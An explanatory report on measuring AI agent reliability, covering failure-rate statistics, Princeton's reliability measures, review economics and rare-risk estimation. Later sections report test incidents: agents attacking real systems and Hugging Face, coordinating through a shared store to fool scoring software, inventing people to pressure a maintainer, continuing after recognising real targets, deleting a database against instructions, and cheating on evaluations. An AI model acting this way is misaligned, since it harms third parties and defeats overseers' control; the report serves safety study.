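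Chemical plants and similar sites use electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 assigns these systems one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that is needed only occasionally, engineers state the target as the probability that it fails when needed. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits this category to systems needed no more than once a year. For systems that are needed more often or work continuously, the target is stated in failures per hour.

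The difference between failures per use and failures per year matters for AI agents. A valve that fails one time in 1,000 and is needed once a year will fail about once in 1,000 years. A refund agent with the same failure rate that handles 1,000 cases a day will fail about once a day. Anyone who borrows a reliability target from another industry therefore has to convert it into failures per day or per year before applying it to an agent.

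The upper limit for each level in the table below comes from *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of training slides. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band in the slides. The table's last column applies the rule of three.

| Target | Highest tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed to show it, at 95% confidence |
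|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours |

Showing that a failure rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For the refund agent, 299 correct refunds would support the limit of 1 in 100. Supporting the limit on disclosing customers' details would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and supporting the limit on deleting the database would take about 30 million.

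Nobody can test an aircraft for 3 billion hours, which is more than 340,000 years, so engineers mostly calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two independent channels for the same function and each fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. The American guidance on these assessments, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying the assumptions and data behind the calculation.

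An employer can't simply copy this by having one AI agent check another. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1%. But as Rabanser and colleagues note, language models often share training data, so their mistakes may coincide. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on 5%.

### The Princeton measures

Testing is still needed to measure how often common failures occur, and a single average isn't enough for that. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and assess them with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

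Consistency of outcomes comes from the variance of the results on one task. If a run succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and it is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The refund agent, with p = 0.9, scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent with p = 0.5 scores 0, because its past results don't help predict the next one. An agent with p = 0 scores 1, because the employer knows in advance that it will fail and can give the task to someone else.

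This happens with real agents. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of 15 agents gets 16.7% of its tasks right but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost the same as an agent that gets 79.1% right.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order on each run, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock, and sometimes after, may complete every order correctly. But when something interrupts it, the problems left to fix will vary from run to run.

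Robustness is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by the accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If rewording the requests reduces the refund agent's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its robustness to wording is 0.9.

For predictability, the agent reports after each task how confident it is of having succeeded. Calibration compares the reported confidence with the actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier measure combines the two. If c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

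1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent A reports 70% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't use its reports to tell which tasks failed. Agent B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is slightly worse, at 0.875 instead of 1, but a manager can use its reports to identify every failure. The Brier measure scores A at 0.79 and B at 0.97, correctly ranking B as more useful to the manager.

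Princeton University averages these three parts, leaving out safety, into an overall reliability score. The score is not a probability. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.69, and the highest score among the 15 agents is 0.87.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants that calls for skills such as searching the web, calculating and reading files. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service and checks the final state of the database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

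Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction in five ways, imitating the abbreviations and typing mistakes of real users. They also changed the formats of dates and data, and made tool calls fail at random with timeouts, server errors and refused connections.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

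| Part of reliability | What happened |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Little improvement. Agents mostly chose the same types of action but varied the order, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones |
| Robustness | Near the maximum for tool failures and changed formats, but uneven for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
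| Safety | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The high scores for handling tool failures mean less than they appear to. Each tool call had a 20% chance of failing, but in Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so the agent receives an error on only about 2% of calls. *Claw-Eval*, which made failures much more frequent, found a sharp drop in the share of tasks that agents completed on all three runs.

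Rabanser and colleagues also corrected their outcome-consistency scores after four readers noticed a mistake. The original formula used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a wider population and is slightly larger than the variance of the runs themselves. For an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five, the formula gave 1 − 0.2/0.16, or −0.25, and the software replaced negative scores with 0. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded four times or twice. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for two.

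The corrected scores in the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87, up from the 0.30 to 0.75 that the team first published. They are now slightly too high rather than too low, because five runs often agree by chance. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

The team made another correction to GAIA after finding that agents could look up the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The final results come from runs in which the team had blocked access to these sources.

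Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. A language model judged the safety violations, and it makes mistakes. The samples are also too small to reveal rare failures. Five runs on 26 tasks make 130 runs. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules in those runs could still break one in up to 2.3% of cases.

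The models in the Princeton tests are also no longer the newest. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run of far more tasks than the older GPT-5.4 did, despite a lower average. Later models may therefore be more consistent than the ones in the Princeton tests.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

One could object that reliability needs no separate attention, because a capable enough system will also be reliable. An agent that gets everything right is perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report complete confidence every time.

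Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose one refund agent fails on all foreign-currency requests, which make up a tenth of the total, and handles the rest correctly. Another fails at random on a tenth of all requests. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second 0.64. The manager can send foreign-currency requests to staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but can't divide the work this way with the second agent because its failures are random.

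The objection is stronger at 99% accuracy, where an employer might tolerate failures in the remaining 1% of cases, even if they are unpredictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this in *New Paper* among the reasons they could be wrong. They answer that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering. No agent came close to that in March 2026, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

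A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they didn't measure this.

They designed the measures so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the score, and this also affects how far the finding of slow progress supports their argument. If an agent improves from always failing a task to succeeding 90% of the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.64, even though it fails 90% less often. Measured reliability can therefore improve only slightly while the number of failures drops sharply, and an employer who pays for each failure will care about how many there are as well as about reliability.

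Some jobs don't call for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, which would score well for consistency but be of little use.

### Assistance and automation

How reliable an agent has to be also depends on whether anyone reads its work before it takes effect. A person reviews an assistant's output and can reject it, whereas the output of an agent that automates a task is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide use of AI programming assistants despite their mistakes. They say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement.

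Air Canada's customer-service chatbot answered customers without review. A customer who needed to attend a family funeral asked it about reduced fares, and it told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket on that advice. The airline then refused his claim because its real policy didn't allow refunds after travel. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay damages.

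The ruling means that an employer should count the cost of a wrong answer even if the customer is the one who acts on it. A mistake about policy can also be worse than its rate suggests, because a chatbot that has the policy wrong may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks.

### How much work to check

It is possible to check only some cases. Suppose a wrong refund that reaches the customer costs $40. Checking a case costs $4, including the time to correct any error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check. Having staff handle a case from scratch costs $10, and they make a mistake in 2% of cases.

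Suppose also that the refund agent reports either high or low confidence, and marks 300 of the 1,000 daily cases as low. How many of the 100 errors are among those 300 depends on the agent's discrimination. With a discrimination score of 0.75, the best in the Princeton tracker, the 300 cases would contain 75 of the errors. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scores only 0.54. With that score, the 300 cases would contain about 37 errors, hardly more than the 30 expected in a random selection.

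| Policy | Cases checked | Errors that get through | Daily cost if an error costs $40 | Daily cost if an error costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Review of low-confidence cases, discrimination 0.75 | 300 | 40 | $2,800 | $17,200 |
| Review of low-confidence cases, discrimination 0.54 | 300 | About 70 | $4,000 | $29,200 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 20 | $4,800 | $12,000 |
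| Staff do all the work | None by agent | 20 | $10,800 | $18,000 |

The costs exclude the price of running the agent, which would be the same for the first four policies. When an error costs $40, checking everything costs more than checking nothing, and the cheapest policy is to check the cases that a well-informed agent marks as doubtful. If the agent's confidence is almost uninformative, checking the cases it marks saves nothing. When an error costs $400, checking everything is cheapest.

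The general rule is to check a case when the expected saving exceeds the price of the check. If q is the probability that the case is wrong, r the share of errors that reviewers catch, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a check, that means

q × r × L > c

With an error cost of $40, q has to be above 12.5% for checking to save money. Only 10% of all cases are wrong, so checking cases at random loses money. But a quarter of the low-confidence cases from the agent with a discrimination of 0.75 are wrong, so checking those saves money. With an error cost of $400, the break-even value of q falls to 1.25%. Even that agent's high-confidence cases are then worth checking, because 3.6% of them are wrong.

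By the same rule, an agent that errs on 1% of cases wouldn't need checking even if each error cost $400. In a job like that, the agent's capability makes it unnecessary to study its failures carefully, as long as no error is much worse than the rest.

Knowing which kinds of requests the agent gets wrong is worth more than any of these policies. If the agent is still 90% accurate but all 100 of its daily failures are foreign-currency requests, the manager can give those requests to staff for $1,000 a day. The staff will get two wrong, so the daily total is $1,080 if each error costs $40 and $1,800 if each costs $400.

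The calculation depends heavily on how attentive the reviewers are. Reviewers who see nine correct refunds for every wrong one may start approving them without reading closely. If each error costs $40 and the reviewers catch only half of them, full review costs $6,000 a day, 50% more than no review. The manager can measure the catch rate by adding a few deliberately wrong cases to the queue and counting how many the reviewers find.

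Review also has to come before the action takes effect. A person who reads the log the next morning can correct a refund for the wrong amount, but can't recall a message that sent one customer's address to another.

### When a rare severe error outweighs the average

All the errors in that calculation cost the same. Now suppose the manager can buy a different agent that succeeds on 95% of cases, so that ordinary errors without review cost $2,000 a day instead of $4,000. But in one case in 100,000, this agent deletes the order database, which costs $1 million. That happens once every 100 days on average, adding $10,000 a day. Despite the agent's higher success rate, its errors cost $12,000 a day, three times as much as those of the 90% agent, assuming the 90% agent never deletes the database.

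A $1 million error that happens once in 250,000 cases costs as much as all the 90% agent's ordinary errors over those cases. An error that rare would not appear in almost 99% of 3,000-run tests, and if it did appear once, it would barely change the success rate.

Averages can also understate the harm from a rare, large loss. A large company can absorb a $1 million loss every few years, but the first one may bankrupt a small company, which would then never receive the later savings on ordinary refunds that the average includes.

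Replit, which runs an online programming service, had a failure of this kind in July 2025. Its AI coding assistant deleted an entire production database (one in live use) despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Rabanser and colleagues think testing could have given early warning, for example by checking whether the assistant still followed the rule against deletion when testers reworded the instructions or changed the task.

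Such tests can reveal a common weakness, but they can't establish that deletion is as rare as one in 10 million. An instruction can't guarantee that either, because it is part of the text the model takes in and only makes some actions less probable. A database account without delete permission rules deletion out, as long as the agent can't gain access to another account.

If the agent does need that power, the manager can reduce the cost of a mistake instead of its probability. If a recent backup cuts the loss from $1 million to $5,000, the 95% agent's rare error adds an average of only $50 a day, which makes that agent the better choice again. Researchers at Princeton University call the ability to undo an agent's actions especially important in automated work, where nobody catches errors before they take effect.

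### Measuring after the agent starts work

The manager can begin with full review and treat the first weeks as a further test on the cases that matter. If the agent handles 3,000 small domestic refunds in a row without an error, its error rate on those is probably below 0.1%, and the manager can stop checking them while still checking the rest. That assumes the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the manager can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 0.125%.

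Results from the first weeks can go out of date even if the agent's instructions stay the same. Developers update their models, and a newer model isn't always more reliable. Other companies change the format of their data, and customers start asking about new products. Researchers at Princeton University therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals and after each update.

Between tests, staff can recheck a random sample of finished cases to see whether the error rate has changed. If they recheck 100 of the 1,000 cases each day, they will usually find about ten errors. If the error rate suddenly doubles to 20%, they will probably notice on the same day. A rise from 10% to 12% is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing it, staff would have to recheck about 1,850 cases, which would take nearly three weeks. Over that time the agent would make about 370 more errors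 than expected. The sample has to include cases that the agent marked as high-confidence, because nobody else looks at those.

Severe failures are too rare to study by sampling, but attempts that safeguards block are more common. If an agent tries to delete a table and the database blocks it, the manager can learn of the weakness from the log without losing the table. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that companies share reports of agents' failures, as pilots and air crews do through America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and classify each by the part of reliability that was missing. A company with 1,000 refunds a day would take about nine months on average to see a failure that occurs once in 270,000 cases. A hundred such companies sharing reports would see one about every three days.

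## Judging harmful actions that occur in only a few runs

The refund manager handles 1,000 cases a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases turns up about every ten days. The developer of the model behind the refund agent has every other customer's runs to worry about as well. If these come to a million a day, a harmful act in one run in 10,000 happens 100 times a day:

expected harmful acts = number of runs × rate = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

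A system that behaves well in 99.99% of runs would act harmfully about 36,500 times a year if it ran a million times a day. To reduce that to once a year, the developer would need to lower the rate to one in 365 million runs. Yet a test of 3,000 runs would have a 74% chance of finding no harmful actions at the original rate of one in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With a million queries a day and a rate of one in a million, they get an average of one harmful output a day. In a footnote, they treat this average as the chance of at least one harmful output, but that chance is 63%. The average is close to the chance only when it is well below one.

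An attacker can discard failed runs and needs only one success in k, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, measures what the attacker can achieve. Good conduct has to be measured by pass^k, the chance that all k runs go well, because the developer can't undo a harmful run. If a system acts harmfully in one of every 10,000 runs on average, the chance of no harmful act in a million independent runs is about 4 in 10^44. Raising that chance to 95% would require a rate below about one in 20 million. By the rule of three, it would take about 58 million test runs without a harmful act to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

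The expected number of harmful acts is the same whether or not the runs are independent, but their spread across days can differ. With independent runs, most days would have between 80 and 120. If a shared cause instead made 700 agents act harmfully at once, one day a week, the average would still be 100 a day, but anyone who checked on the other six days would find nothing wrong.

### AISI's 122 runs

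In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in 122 runs across two cyber ranges, one existing and one new. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
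| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate is 8% overall, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be 4% to 15%, and two equally well-behaved models would differ by this much only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

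In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thinks only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

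AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because other agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

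Milder rule-breaking is more widespread. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on at least some of its cyber evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal, so most of these attempts may not have endangered anyone.

### What switched-off safeguards do to a rate

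GPT-6 Astra later showed similar behaviour in simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent evaluations in which the model created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in AISI's tests, Astra took such out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the task spelled out its limits.

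AISI measured its July rates on models running without the developers' filters, so customers using the public versions should see such behaviour less often. The rates are most relevant to developers' own laboratories, where researchers often run models unfiltered, and to anyone who finds a way around the filters.

Whether a model completes an attack depends on its skill as well as its tendency to break the rules. Suppose two models each start an attack in 40% of runs, but one completes three quarters of its attacks and the other only a quarter. The first completes an attack in 30% of runs and the second in 10%, although both are equally likely to attempt one. Testers therefore need to count attempts and completions separately.

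OpenAI's own test measures whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results. The tests probably create different incentives to exceed scope, and a model can stay within scope on one but not the other. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would overestimate how well Astra keeps to its limits.

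### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI built that test after a much larger incident. In July 2026, the company was using ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws, to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. Many found they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all shared, and some reached the internet through it.

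METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production server workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

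Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. OpenAI had also trained the internal model, which did most of the damage, to be highly persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

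OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, whereas METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers but expected a check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never implemented that check.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals OpenAI missed. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the shared store since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

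How rare the behaviour was depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 2.3% of all agents if OpenAI launched 30,000, and 58% of those that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Attacking looks like an occasional lapse at 2.3%, but at over 90% it looks like the normal response to an unusual situation. Testing more agents in proper isolation would not have revealed the behaviour, because the agents influenced each other.

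METR's figures are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts, and they couldn't run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

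The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Claude searched for its fictional target, found real companies instead, and attacked them with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

| Model | What it did | After signs that the target was real |
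|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Reached a company database with several hundred rows of live data | Concluded that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then broke into a security company | Argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

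Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the break-in. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It would be unsound to project from this rate that a million runs a day would produce 43 break-ins a day, because most customers don't tell Claude to break into anything, and the public version has safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked these actions. But the rate could be far higher among runs where Claude had a working route to a real target, since many of the 141,006 runs may not have had one.

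### Unreliable, capable or both

Nobody chose the victims in these incidents, unlike in the attacks directed by people. Each incident was a failure of reliability in the sense used for the refund agent, because the system didn't behave as required when conditions changed. The failures were all severe, but they differ in how much the model was to blame and how much capability they revealed.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's training to act as its developers intend. That is fair for the early part of each run, when Claude had false information about where it was. It doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after it had identified the system as real in its written reasoning. The break-ins reveal little new capability, because exploiting weak passwords doesn't take much skill.

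The Hugging Face intrusion showed both unreliability and capability. The agents found previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level access to a company's live infrastructure. No number of successes on a practice network could have proved that they could do this. But the capability came partly from the agents working together. METR thinks they reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. The pass@k formula assumes independent runs, so it can understate what many cooperating agents can achieve.

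AISI's most serious case is closer to a pure failure of conduct. The agent deceived real people for some time, which took some skill, but the attack failed.

METR found that the persistent agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined the attack anyway. This counts against the objection that they were only doing what a hacking test demands and that the fault lay with testers who forgot to contain them. Better containment would have prevented most of the harm, but it wouldn't have made the agents reliable, just as an employer couldn't rely on a worker who follows the rules only where a lock makes breaking them impossible.

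### Estimating a rare behaviour before release

Running a model until it does something harmful is slow if that happens only once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues first showed how much a small sample misses. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had received at least one. For the best model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

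Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even a tiny error rate matters over 10,000 samples per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mistakenly find a harmful answer for 63% of requests. The 17.9% result suggests this judge was more accurate than that, at least on one model's answers.

Their shortcut is called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, so that harmful answers become common, and then correct for the adjustment. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

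estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully one time in five, and the original model is on average 2,000 times less likely to write those answers. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, there will be about 100 harmful answers, each counting as 1/2,000 on average. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time.

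In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original could, and if the tester can read the probabilities of both. It would also be harder to apply to an agent, because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token, and over a run of millions of tokens a few extreme values could dominate the estimate.

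The method gives the risk for one request, but the risk varies between requests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore also needs to predict the highest risk among the requests it hasn't tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, attempt this. They measure the probability that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, the trend is

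−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

where C and s come from the test data. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in the number of requests reduces −ln Q by a third.

| One request in | Produces the behaviour at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 60 | Forecast |

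A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the behaviour, even though 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces it one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions (models without the later safety training), using requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

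The extrapolation assumes that the test requests come from the same population as those in real use, and that the riskiest requests follow the same trend as less risky ones. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's refusals. Because it uses only ten data points, a different set of test requests can change the forecast considerably. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, not of every answer that might help someone do harm.

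The Hugging Face intrusion would have violated the first two assumptions. Data from agents working alone contain no trend that could be extrapolated to 700 agents working together.

### Why test rates may not carry over

A developer can correct for some differences between tests and use by measuring the rate of harmful actions in each type of situation and weighting it by how often that type occurs in use. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of runs where the task is impossible and in one in 10,000 other runs. If 22% of test tasks are impossible, the test will show a rate of 2.2%. If only 0.5% of real tasks are impossible, the rate in use will be 0.06%. That is about 37 times lower, but at a million runs a day, the agent would still do something harmful in about 600 of them.

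Impossible tasks occur in ordinary work. In OpenAI's first example of an agent trying to get around the shared software store, the agent was working on a spreadsheet task that referred to online files, but it had no internet access.

Safeguards lower the rate further. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 48.2%, that reduction would leave a rate below about one in 200 on impossible hacking tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated browsing and office work, which is closer to what most customers do. Both results come from OpenAI's tests of its own products.

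An agent may behave differently when it believes it is being tested, and this is much harder to correct for. Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that its surroundings were simulated. If it would have held back in a setting it believed was real, the test overstates the danger in use. A test would understate the danger of a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. AISI couldn't determine how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

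The weighting also works only for situations that the developer thought to test, so the developer has to keep checking runs after release. If a system acts harmfully in one run in 10,000 on average, a random sample of 30,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful act, which reviewers must then recognise. Reviews on that scale are practical. Anthropic began searching its 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

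## Setting risk thresholds and deciding on release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they can review how the public uses it. Most leading developers have therefore published descriptions of the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered able to break into many well-protected systems, but cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its assigned tasks.

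### What the thresholds specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many critical systems hardened against attack without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development.

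The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected its members' cyber thresholds. It lists Anthropic's as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and Google DeepMind's as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means the extra ability people gain from the model.

| Threshold | Success rate | Number of attempts | Cost | Human help |
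|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not given | Not given | No figure, though the concern is attacks at scale | Little or none |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not given | Not given | Not given | None beyond setting the goal |
| Anthropic | Not given | Not given | Not given | Any amount, since helping and automating both count |
| Google DeepMind | Not given, though expected harm depends on it | Not given | Not given | The model assists an attacker |
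| Meta, second of three levels | "Reliable", with no figure | Not given | Not given | None in finding the flaws |

Meta is the only member to mention reliability in its threshold. Its second level requires "reliable exploitation" of serious unknown flaws before defenders can find and fix them. That could mean a model that usually writes a working exploit, or one that occasionally writes an exploit that works every time. Under the first reading, a model that succeeds once in 100 runs would fall below the threshold, although an attacker who tests exploits in private needs only one success.

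The developers' thresholds are more specific about attackers' skill than about numbers. Amazon's threshold describes an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Microsoft's levels vary partly with the attacker's skill. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift, so each developer has to use its own judgment. It also leaves open how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

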